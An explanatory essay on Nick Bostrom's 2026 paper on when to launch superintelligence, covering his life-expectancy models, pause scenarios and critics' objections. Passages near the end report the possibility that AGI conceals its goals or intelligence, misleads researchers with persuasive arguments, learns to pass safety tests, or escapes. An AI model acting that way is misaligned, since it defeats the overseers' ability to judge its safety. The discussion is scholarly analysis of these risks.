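# Nick Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence": the model, its conclusions and its critics

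## What does the paper ask, and on whose behalf?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about when humanity should start using artificial intelligence that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom weighs two dangers to people alive today. A superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it is deployed, though longer safety research beforehand would probably reduce that risk. But during the delay, people would keep dying of old age and disease, which a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure. Bostrom builds a series of mathematical models to find the date that gives existing people the most life in expectation. In many of the models, that date is quite soon.

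Bostrom doesn't precisely define superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human abilities in all areas), because his models don't depend on exact definitions. They assume a "launch", a single moment when superintelligence goes into full use and either succeeds or kills everyone. He accepts that the real process may be gradual, and expects the same trade-offs to apply.

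Bostrom has a background in physics, computational neuroscience and logic as well as philosophy. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and then founded a nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), did a lot to make the dangers of AI a public topic, so "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" surprised some readers by leaning towards speed.

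Bostrom published the paper as a PDF and on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, and readers were arguing about it by mid-February 2026. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract the same month in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom promised a revised version, but the paper was still at version 1.0 in August 2026, and no revision seems to have come out since. The PDF and the LessWrong version differ in at least one important word. In the PDF, Bostrom calls it "clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he calls it "plausible", which fits the argument better because the claim rests on guesses about future medicine.

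### Roulette or surgery

Bostrom is answering people who want AI development to stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Their treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Other writers think even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium.

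Bostrom turns the book's title around to argue that there is no safe option: if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He also expects other threats to the world's survival to grow as technologies besides AI become more powerful, and says a well-behaved superintelligence could help manage them.

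This is why he rejects a popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, which Hunt and Yampolskiy used in a 2023 article. Someone who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient has several months to live, with a small daily risk of death that keeps adding up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how much risk the patient will accept, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available later.

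The comparison with surgery corrects the mistake of treating the status quo as free of deaths. But a surgeon may offer a desperate patient a very dangerous operation because the patient can say no, and eight billion people cannot each accept or refuse a launch. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on LessWrong, that Bostrom's version has a social planner decide about the surgery and leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can inform a choice, whoever ends up making it. That seems right as a defence of doing the calculations, but it doesn't solve the problem of consent. The cases also differ in who survives a failure, since a failed operation kills one person, whose family and society carry on, while a failed launch leaves nobody alive.

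### Which people, and which considerations

How much that last difference matters depends on whose interests count. Bostrom adopts a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The alternative is an *impersonal* view, which also counts everyone who might exist in the future. On the person-affecting view, human extinction amounts to about eight billion deaths, and the generations who would never be born add nothing to the loss. On the impersonal view, those generations could easily be the largest part of the loss, so a small cut in the risk of extinction can justify a long wait.

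In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but that its implications are worth knowing because it might be one component of a more complex ethical position. He had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective as well, but dropped that part to keep the text from getting too long, and warned that he might never write it. One critic complained that Bostrom often leaves out these limits in the paper, for example when he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "if you hold this view".

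His second restriction is to *mundane* considerations, those that an educated modern person would not find outlandish once they accept that the technology is possible. He calls everything else *arcane*, including the idea that we live in a computer simulation, aliens, trade between superintelligences, theology, infinite ethics, and digital minds with moral status. He thinks these things are important, but harder to handle and liable to obscure some simpler points. Including them could also make a person's expected lifespan infinite both with and without AGI, and then comparing expected years would not show which option is better. The models therefore leave out, for example, the welfare of the AI systems themselves, even if those systems turn out to be capable of suffering.

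### Bostrom's earlier views and earlier models

Bostrom discussed the costs and benefits of hurrying or slowing the development of superintelligence as early as 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In "Astronomical Waste", from the same year, he argued that on the impersonal view even very long delays to technology can in theory be worth it, provided they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. In *Superintelligence*, he noted that the person-affecting view favours speed, since almost everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century. But he closed the book by naming the reduction of existential risk as the main moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. The 2026 paper fully develops the person-affecting argument, which he had made only in passing, and leaves the impersonal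 one unchanged.

Others had already modelled the timing question, mostly on the impersonal view. Binder (2021) weighed the one-off risk of introducing superintelligence against the background risks that build up without it. In that model, one should wait until another year of safety work adds no more to the chance of survival than another year of background risk takes away. Jones (2024) modelled a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depended heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off, and the tolerable risk was much higher when AI also lowered death rates. Bostrom focuses on that last effect, longer lives for people who already exist.

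### Launch now or never

Bostrom's first model leaves out timing. It compares existing people's life expectancy if superintelligence is launched immediately with their life expectancy if it is never launched.

If nobody ever launches, the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (roughly 73 years) and rounding. This crude method probably gives a slightly low estimate, because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine can keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. Someone who faces the same small chance of death every year lives, on average, for one divided by that chance, so a rate of 0.07% gives 1 ÷ 0.0007,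 or around 1,400 years. People would no longer age, but they would still die, mainly from accidents and other external causes.

Now let x be the *catastrophe probability*, the chance that the launch kills everyone, which Bostrom writes as P(doom). A launch gives 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and nothing otherwise, so it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

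If the probability of catastrophe is 50%, the average person can expect to live another 700 years. At 97% they can expect another 42 years, slightly more than they can now, and at 98% another 28.

The general version adds a weight for how good life is. Write m₀ for the yearly chance of death before launch (1 in 40) and m₁ for the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400), and let q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of a year of life before and after. The expected amount of life, adjusted for quality, is q₀/m₀ without a launch and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with one. The launch comes out ahead when

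x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom also works out a much more modest case, in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing itself resists treatment. These are the highest catastrophe probabilities at which an immediate launch still breaks even:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
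| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Only the ratio between the two life expectancies matters here, so the exact inputs make less difference than one might expect. If people have 50 years left instead of 40, the threshold in the first case falls only from 97.1% to 96.4%. Age hardly matters either, since someone with ten years to live breaks even at 99.3% and someone with sixty at 95.7%. When a LessWrong reader objected to the figure of 1,400 years, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. In the paper he calls it conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

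It is conservative only if the cure for ageing arrives, though. Without the cure, the threshold drops to 1 in 3, as the second row of the table shows, and most of what could raise it again comes from guesses about quality of life. That is still far above the 1-in-10 risk that some of Bostrom's opponents consider intolerable, so he disagrees with them even on the modest assumptions. But on those assumptions, the claim about "doomer" levels of risk holds only if life after the launch is many times better than life now.

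The model also assumes that everybody gets the treatment. Another LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would be roughly 1 in 80,000. The model treats every failure as death, which scores zero. A third reader worried about outcomes worse than death, such as the people who control the AI keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. Such an outcome would need a negative score, and any real chance of it would lower the break-even risk.

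### The objection from footnote 21

The strongest objection to the 97% figure starts from a footnote. Bostrom explains there that his catastrophe probability means the chance of human extinction, and that one could more generally read it as the *expected fraction* of humanity that dies at launch. A LessWrong commenter applied the second reading to a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give 1,400 years to each of the remaining 3%. Nearly everyone would find this launch monstrous, but it satisfies the same inequality, because the average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, against 40 without a launch.

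The commenter went on to argue that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the certain version. In the certain version, some 250 million people survive and can have descendants, while the gamble carries a 97% chance that nobody survives. The commenter concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about what comes after us should prefer the certain version, even though we all find it monstrous. If the problem is unfairness, the survivors could be chosen by lot, or in whole clusters of family and friends so that fewer people are bereaved.

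Bostrom replied that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and that it would be misleading to say so. It shows only that, under its stated assumptions, life expectancy rises at any risk up to that level. It doesn't account for how the years are distributed, or for the possibility that people value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. He also suggested two reasons to treat the cases differently. Actively killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to proceed, even if the numbers are the same. And a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

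The first part of this reply works. The 97% is a break-even point for one quantity, and the commenter conceded that the wording should have been clearer. The other two parts are weaker. In the commenter's example, the deaths can result from the launch itself, as the footnote describes, so nobody has to kill anyone in a separate act. The launch is also equally deliberate in both versions. Anyone who prefers the gamble on grounds of equality must count it as an advantage that a failed launch leaves no survivors who are better off than those who died.

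The commenter also pointed out that the problem is not limited to the simple model. Even when developers can wait for AI to become safer, the date with the highest life expectancy can still carry a large risk, 32% in one case the commenter calculated. Bostrom's disclaimer covers that figure too, if he means it only as a statement about life expectancy. But he writes in the abstract that high catastrophe probabilities are "often worth accepting", which follows from the arithmetic only if average life expectancy, suitably adjusted, should decide the matter. The 3% example is a good reason to doubt that it should.

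## How long is it worth waiting for AI to become safer?

In his second model, Bostrom adds an alternative to launching superintelligence now or never, which is to launch it later and more safely. Most people who worry about superintelligence prefer this option. During the wait, people keep dying at the ordinary rate while safety researchers lower the chance that the launch kills everyone. The trade-off is close to the one in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), except that the harm from waiting is ordinary deaths rather than threats to the whole world.

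### The basic model

The death rates are the same as before: m₀ = 1/40 a year until launch, and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The new ingredient is g, the fraction by which a year of safety work reduces the catastrophe probability. If g is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and to 40.5% after two. To handle parts of years, Bostrom converts g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), which is 0.105 when g is 10%. A launch after t years then carries a risk of

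p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt),

where p₀ is the risk of launching today. The average person's remaining life expectancy, counted from today, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive by the chance of success and by 1,400 years.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year. Launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years (50% of 1,400). Waiting one year lowers the risk to 45%, which adds 70 years (5% of 1,400). But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 55% chance of 1,400 years, which lowers the average by about 19 years. Living through the year of waiting adds about one year. The net gain is about 52 years, so waiting is clearly worth it.

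Each further year helps less, because 10% of a smaller risk is a smaller cut. The deaths also cost more as the launch gets safer, since the people who die miss a better chance. In yearly terms, waiting pays as long as

r × p / m₁ + 1 > m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁.

The left side is the life that safety work saves, plus the year people live through. The right side is the life that ordinary deaths cost. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the *launch threshold*, the risk at or below which it is best to launch at once:

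p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

In the example, this is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6%. The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall to that level, ln(p₀/p*) ÷ r, or 9.4 years.

| Launch after | People still alive | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 88% | 29.5% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 18.6% | 910 years |
| 15 years | 69% | 10.3% | 876 years |
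| 50 years | 29% | 0.3% | 430 years |

A 50-year wait makes the launch almost perfectly safe, but most people die before it comes. Launching after 5 years or after 15 gives nearly the same life expectancy, within 4% of the best possible figure, but the chance of killing everyone is almost three times as high at 5 years. So the model gives only weak reasons to prefer 9.4 years to 15, and anyone who cares even a little about something besides their own lifespan could easily prefer 15.

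### Why the speed of safety work matters so much

One might expect faster safety progress to justify longer waits, but the relationship goes up and then down. With a starting risk of 50%, these are the results for different rates of progress:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch threshold | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
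| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting barely reduces the risk, and the people who die in the meantime gain nothing from it. When progress is very fast, it is worth waiting for a much lower risk, but the risk falls to that level soon. If launching now would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, the longest optimal wait is 9.6 years, which occurs when the rate of progress is about 8% a year. Below about 2.3% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, despite the 50% risk.

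Higher starting risks can produce longer waits. Bostrom's table of results for this model contains a mistake, which a reader of the LessWrong version found after programming the formula. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as in the neighbouring cell for 80%. The correct figure is 31.4 years.

The acceptable risk could therefore be 50% or 3% depending on the rate of progress, which is largely guesswork. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Other modellers have assumed much faster progress than 10% a year. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), unpaced development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a year of safety research multiplies the later hazard by about 0.36. If that reduction applied to the whole hazard, the chance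 of catastrophe would fall to about 39%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) similarly starts from a judgment that a 12-month pause would lower the probability to 40%.

These models spread the danger over a period of development, so their numbers don't transfer exactly to a single launch. But halving the risk in a year is roughly what Bostrom calls "brisk" progress, and at that rate the example gives a wait of about four years and a launch at 3.4% risk. Someone who believes these calibrations should find Bostrom's method much less alarming than it looks from the 18.6% figure. It should seem more alarming to anyone who thinks safety research is barely working, because the best choice under the model is then to go ahead at very high risk. Bostrom assumes a steady rate of progress here and lets it vary by stage in a later model.

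### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

So far, a year of life in the 28th century has counted as much as a year of life starting now. Many economists would apply a *discount rate*, which makes future life count for less because it comes later. The model already includes the chance of dying first, so this discount reflects only impatience. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years of an ordinary remaining life count as 18.

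If the choice is between launching now and never, this lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%, so with no safety progress and a 50% risk, never launching is now the better choice in the model. The example changes much less, because waiting can still make the launch safe enough. The best wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years, and the risk at launch falls to 15.1%.

Bostrom next supposes that life after the launch is also better, and brings back the quality weights q₀ and q₁. With discount rate ρ, the threshold becomes

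p* = (m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the wait in the example drops to 6.7 years and the risk at launch rises to 24.7%. If it is ten times as good, the wait is 4.1 years. Further improvements make little difference, and even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the threshold would rise only to (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r), or 34.3%, and the best wait would still be 3.6 years. In that case, life before the launch counts for practically nothing, so the best wait is the one that maximises the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. A better life after the launch increases the loss from dying during the wait and the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion.

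A better life after the launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. When quality of life stays the same, discounting always delays the launch, because it gives less weight to the distant centuries that make the gamble attractive. But when life gets much better, an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon. Discounting brings the launch forward if q₁/q₀ is greater than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r. In the example, life only has to get 23% better for this to happen, but with progress of 1% a year, it has to become about 3.4 times as good. This is why a higher discount rate can shorten some waits and lengthen others in Bostrom's tables, even though life is twice as good in all of them.

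The last refinement is *risk aversion*. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. Bostrom models this by valuing x discounted, quality-adjusted years at

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where a higher γ means that each extra year adds less. He takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics. At that value, twice as much life is worth only 1.67 times as much, and a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning before taking the coin flip.

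| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Risk aversion, γ = 0.26 | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Bostrom also tries γ = 0.15 and γ = 0.35, which give waits of 7.7 and 9.0 years, and a differently shaped curve, which gives 7.4. The refinements largely cancel out, at least in this example. This is some evidence that the basic result is robust to changes in how people value their own years of life, but all these versions keep the same death rate and the same steady safety progress.

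### Does the 1,400-year figure drive the result?

The 1,400-year figure attracts a lot of attention. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) presented it as Bostrom's estimate of what AI might achieve. The LessWrong reader who called it arbitrary suspected that using a million or a billion years instead would have made the model's answer "launch immediately" for almost any plausible inputs.

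Even if people lived for ever after a successful launch, making m₁ zero, the threshold in the example would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the best wait would shorten only from 9.4 years to 9.1. As with very good lives, a larger prize increases both what people lose by dying before the launch and what they lose by dying in it.

Smaller figures make much more difference. If a successful launch gave people 60 years, as in Bostrom's modest case, instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to 6.4% and the best wait would be 19.5 years. So the best wait depends a great deal on whether there is a cure for ageing, and hardly at all on whether that cure gives us a thousand years or a million.

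### Would launch day ever come?

Another reader worried about an infinite regress in which the launch is postponed forever. Suppose the model favours a three-year wait. A year later, the people then alive, who also have 40 years ahead of them, would run it again and get another three-year wait.

For the basic model, this is a mistake. The second calculation starts from a lower risk, because a year of safety work has reduced it, while the threshold stays the same. In the example, the risk after one year is 45% and the threshold is still 18.6%, so the remaining wait is 8.4 years. After nine years, the remaining wait is about four months.

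The objection has some force against the risk-averse version. In that version, someone who starts at 50% should launch after 8.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 20.6%. But in Bostrom's table, someone who starts at 20% should wait another 1.1 years. The two answers conflict because the model counts only life from the date of the calculation onwards. Each time people rerun it, a failed launch would leave them with no further life, the outcome the risk-averse formula penalises most. If they repeat the calculation every year, they launch a year or two later.

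Bostrom is more concerned about procrastination. People often dread immediate harms far more than distant ones, like a swimmer who means to get in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge might postpone it, then do the same on the next date. He notes that the delay could be endless even if people's preferences were consistent, if the decision always falls to people who are healthy and not very old, and who would each do better to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is less confident that a single dominant developer or an international body would avoid it.

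### Longer lives without superintelligence

If people can live much longer without superintelligence, they have less reason to hurry. One LessWrong critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such life extension is.

Bostrom considers what would follow if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as would now die during a wait of less than ten years, and he agrees that waiting that long might make sense. But he expects any sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI to be an increase. New medicines need long clinical trials before they reach most of the world, whereas AI could quickly help people make bioweapons or set off a major war. If the death rate doubled to 1 in 20, the best wait in the basic example would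 shrink to 4.3 years.

Bostrom also uses a more detailed model, where safety work goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, to test what happens if mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 before launch. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, this fall lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. He describes the change at the 3% rate as not dramatic, though in this scenario the pause becomes almost five times as long.

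Much of the remaining hurry comes from impatience. In the worked example with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, if nobody died of anything before or after launch, the best wait would still be only about 14 years, with an 11% risk of extinction at launch. People who could otherwise live forever would accept that risk so that a better life could start sooner. That seems a good reason to distrust a 3% discount rate when the stakes are this high.

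Several readers also asked about *cryonics*, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or, better still, in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best wait. He thinks there is a fair chance, which he doesn't quantify, that current preservation methods are already good enough, but hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles look formidable. Longevity treatments would be easier to spread, but progress has been slow. He hopes AI might speed it up even before full superintelligence, which he counts as another reason for any pause to come late.

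In the basic example, doubling remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80 lowers the threshold to 10% and lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 15.3 years. Cryonics that could save half of those who die would have about the same effect.

But the model's death rate may be too high even without a breakthrough. A rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean 200 million annual deaths among the world's eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. The model's average remaining lifespan is right, but its risk of death is the same every year, whereas most deaths actually come in old age. It therefore overstates deaths in the early years of a wait by a factor of more than three.

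This correction matters because the launch threshold depends on the death rate around the time of launch. If today's actual rate continued, the best wait in the basic example would be almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would be 6%. The rate will rise as the people now alive grow older. At 1% a year, the wait would be 17 years and the risk 8%. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the same correction lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 10.3. Bostrom, who mentions such dangers in the comments, could argue that the background rate should also include deaths from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters, but these would have to average nearly 140 million a year to bring the rate back up to 1 in 40.

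## Why go fast first and pause later, and could a pause work?

In the models so far, AGI could be launched on any day and safety work advances at a steady pace. In reality, nobody can launch AGI yet, and safety researchers may learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Bostrom therefore splits the time before launch into Phase 1, which lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2, which is any deliberate pause after that.

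### The safety windfall

During Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems, work on theory and devise methods that they hope will carry over to AGI. In Phase 2, they can run AGI itself under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails, and get it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to produce a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by a slowdown as researchers use up the easiest ideas. He divides the pause into four stages:

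| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk left at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% of the original |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

After 0.3 years of risk falling at 70% a year, 0.3^0.3 ≈ 0.70 of the original risk remains, and a year at 25% brings this down to 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.52. So the first 1.3 years of the pause remove about 48% of the risk. Bostrom assumes that safety improves by 5% or 10% a year in Phase 1, where the same reduction would take nearly 13 years at 5% or about six at 10%.

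He then works out the best pause in eight scenarios, with a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and moderate risk aversion. These are his results for three of them, all with 5% progress in Phase 1 and stage 2c:

| Risk of launching today | AGI ready now | AGI ready in 5 years | AGI ready in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | no pause |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
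| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years |

The pauses get shorter when AGI is further away, because the risk already falls during Phase 1. If it falls by 5% a year for twenty years, it will have fallen by 64% before the pause begins.

The best pause often lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when stages 2a, 2b and 2c end. Across all eight scenarios, a pause is best in 44 combinations, and in 32 of them it should end exactly when a stage does. This happens because the launch threshold depends on how fast the risk is falling. With these settings, the threshold is about 2% while safety improves by 70% a year, 8% or 9% at 25% a year, and about 27% at 5% a year. Someone who starts with a 50% risk has a 26% risk after 1.3 years, when stage 2b ends. That is about three times the threshold during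 stage 2b, but it is low enough to launch once the threshold rises to about 27%.

The lengths of the stages are guesses, like the rates of progress, and the results are sensitive to them. If stage 2b lasted two years instead of one, the best pause in the 50% case would be 2.3 years, and the risk at launch would be 20%. If progress stayed at 25% a year, the best pause would be almost five years, and the risk about 9%. With no windfall and a steady 5% a year, the best pause would be about nine years, and the risk 31%. So the advice to pause briefly depends on the slowdown as much as on the burst. Someone who agrees that researchers will learn a lot from the real system, but expects that learning to continue for several years, should want a much longer pause than Bostrom's tables give.

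### How the advice to hurry arises

In the results above, the date when AGI becomes available is fixed. Bostrom next lets the decision-maker shorten or skip Phase 1. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and launching today would carry a 20% risk. The best plan is then to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch almost 19 years ahead of schedule.

This plan carries about a 10% risk of human extinction. Keeping to the original schedule, with a 3.6-month pause at the end, would lower the risk to 5%, but at the model's death rate, about 40% of the people now alive would die before the launch. On average, a person alive today has an 87% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch under the faster plan, compared with 57% on the original schedule. Hurrying is still the better choice under the model, even though it doubles the risk of extinction.

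The advice is less secure when AI is more dangerous. If launching today would carry an 80% risk, the model's best plan is to launch in about seven years, at a risk of 31%. Waiting for the default date and then pausing would reduce the risk to 15%, but people now alive would have a 50% chance of surviving, compared with 58% on the faster plan. These figures assume a death rate of 2.5% a year. At 1%, which is closer to the real rate, the slower plan gives them a better chance of surviving, 69% compared with 64%.

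The model also makes hurrying look better than it probably is, because the windfall is the same size however short Phase 1 was. A laboratory that built AGI tomorrow would get the same 48% reduction in 1.3 years as one that had spent two decades studying weaker systems. This seems unlikely, since researchers would use those decades to develop tools and methods they could later apply to AGI. However, before 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and some people in the field now think much of the theory from those years has little bearing on current systems. If early safety work is often wasted, skipping some of it does less harm.

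Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 very much, because it depends mainly on how hard AGI is to build and on investment decisions by companies in intense competition. He expects a small change in the length of the pause to matter more than an equally small change in Phase 1. Still, some policies slow AI down as a side effect, such as taxes on data centres, limits on chip exports, or laws that make it harder to lay off workers. He thinks it would be useful to know whether this slowing is a harm or a benefit.

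Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to slow down before deploying it. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* describes Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence. That description fits the results in which Phase 1 can be shortened. But for someone who can't affect when AGI arrives, the paper is mostly an argument for a pause, often a longer one than a company with close competitors could manage.

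### Would safety work really speed up?

A windfall is plausible partly because it is easier to find faults in a machine once it exists, and because AGI could do a lot of research very quickly. But AI may help most with work that people can easily check, such as code and mathematics. Deciding whether a superintelligent system is safe may depend on harder judgements about how it will behave in untested situations, and an AI that is good at producing persuasive arguments could mislead researchers about this. A safety programme might then produce more papers without reducing the risk by anything like 70% a year.

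AGI might also hide its faults. Häggström makes this point in response to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had said that people in the industry would know if a data centre contained the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Häggström thinks a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would probably understand its situation well enough to conceal its goals or even its intelligence. He adds that existing systems are already beginning to show this kind of awareness. If he is right, having the real system would still be useful, but researchers would have to treat their findings with suspicion.

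Another problem is that AGI in the model can't hurt anyone before launch. Researchers can study it for years with no chance that it escapes, that somebody steals it, or that its owner uses it to seize power. An extra 2.5% yearly chance of such a disaster would have the same effect on the calculation as doubling the ordinary death rate, which Bostrom tries in a separate table. With the doubled rate, if AGI is ready now, the best pause stays at 1.3 years when the starting risk is 50%, but falls from 6.3 years to 2.6 when the risk is 80%. Such a danger is a reason to keep a late pause short and to do more of the safety work before AGI exists, though the model can't account for the benefit of doing that work earlier.

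### Letting test results decide

In Bostrom's last timing model, the decision-maker no longer knows how risky AGI is. The starting risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 40% chance of killing everyone fails the test 40% of the time. After each result, the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the seven starting levels, then decides whether to launch or continue the safety work.

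If AGI is available today, the average risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test, about two months into the pause. Safe systems pass more often, so a pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is therefore to let the test results determine how long the pause lasts. If AGI is available now and progress in stage 2c is 5%, Bostrom finds that the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. With tests, the average pause is 1.4 years if the system's risk began at 1% and 8.9 years if it began at 99%.

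Testing raises expected utility only slightly, by between 0.06% and 3.6% across the eight scenarios, which Bostrom attributes to the tests being rare and insensitive. Only two tests fit into the first 1.3 years, when safety work is moving fastest. More frequent tests should be more useful, provided that their results reflect how safe the system is. But the model treats each result as new evidence, and a system that had learned to pass would pass every time. Repeated passes would then make the decision-maker more confident without making anyone safer. Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

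Bostrom presents these results inconsistently. He writes that the seven risk levels apply at the start of Phase 2, but his numbers work only if they are the risks of launching today, which Phase 1 then reduces. In the scenario where AGI is 20 years away and safety improves by 10% a year, he gives an average risk at launch of 4.2% after a fixed pause of 0.3 years. If the seven levels applied at the start of the pause, the figure would be 35%. Readers who follow the text will think the launches the model recommends are much riskier than they are. In the same scenario, a recommended pause averaging 5.4 months seems to apply to a system that is 99% likely to kill everyone, but the risk has fallen to 12% by the time that pause starts.

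### How a pause could go wrong

In the models, whoever decides on a pause gets exactly that pause. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to stop when it matters, and people may ignore later warnings if earlier ones go unheeded and no disaster follows. Work could also move underground or to less careful countries, or governments could sign a treaty and cheat. If a ban exempts national security, development could shift to the military, with less openness and more interest in weapons.

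He also worries that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends. A short moratorium might also become a permanent ban, or the system that enforces it might become a totalitarian state. He allows that even unsuccessful calls for a pause could do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

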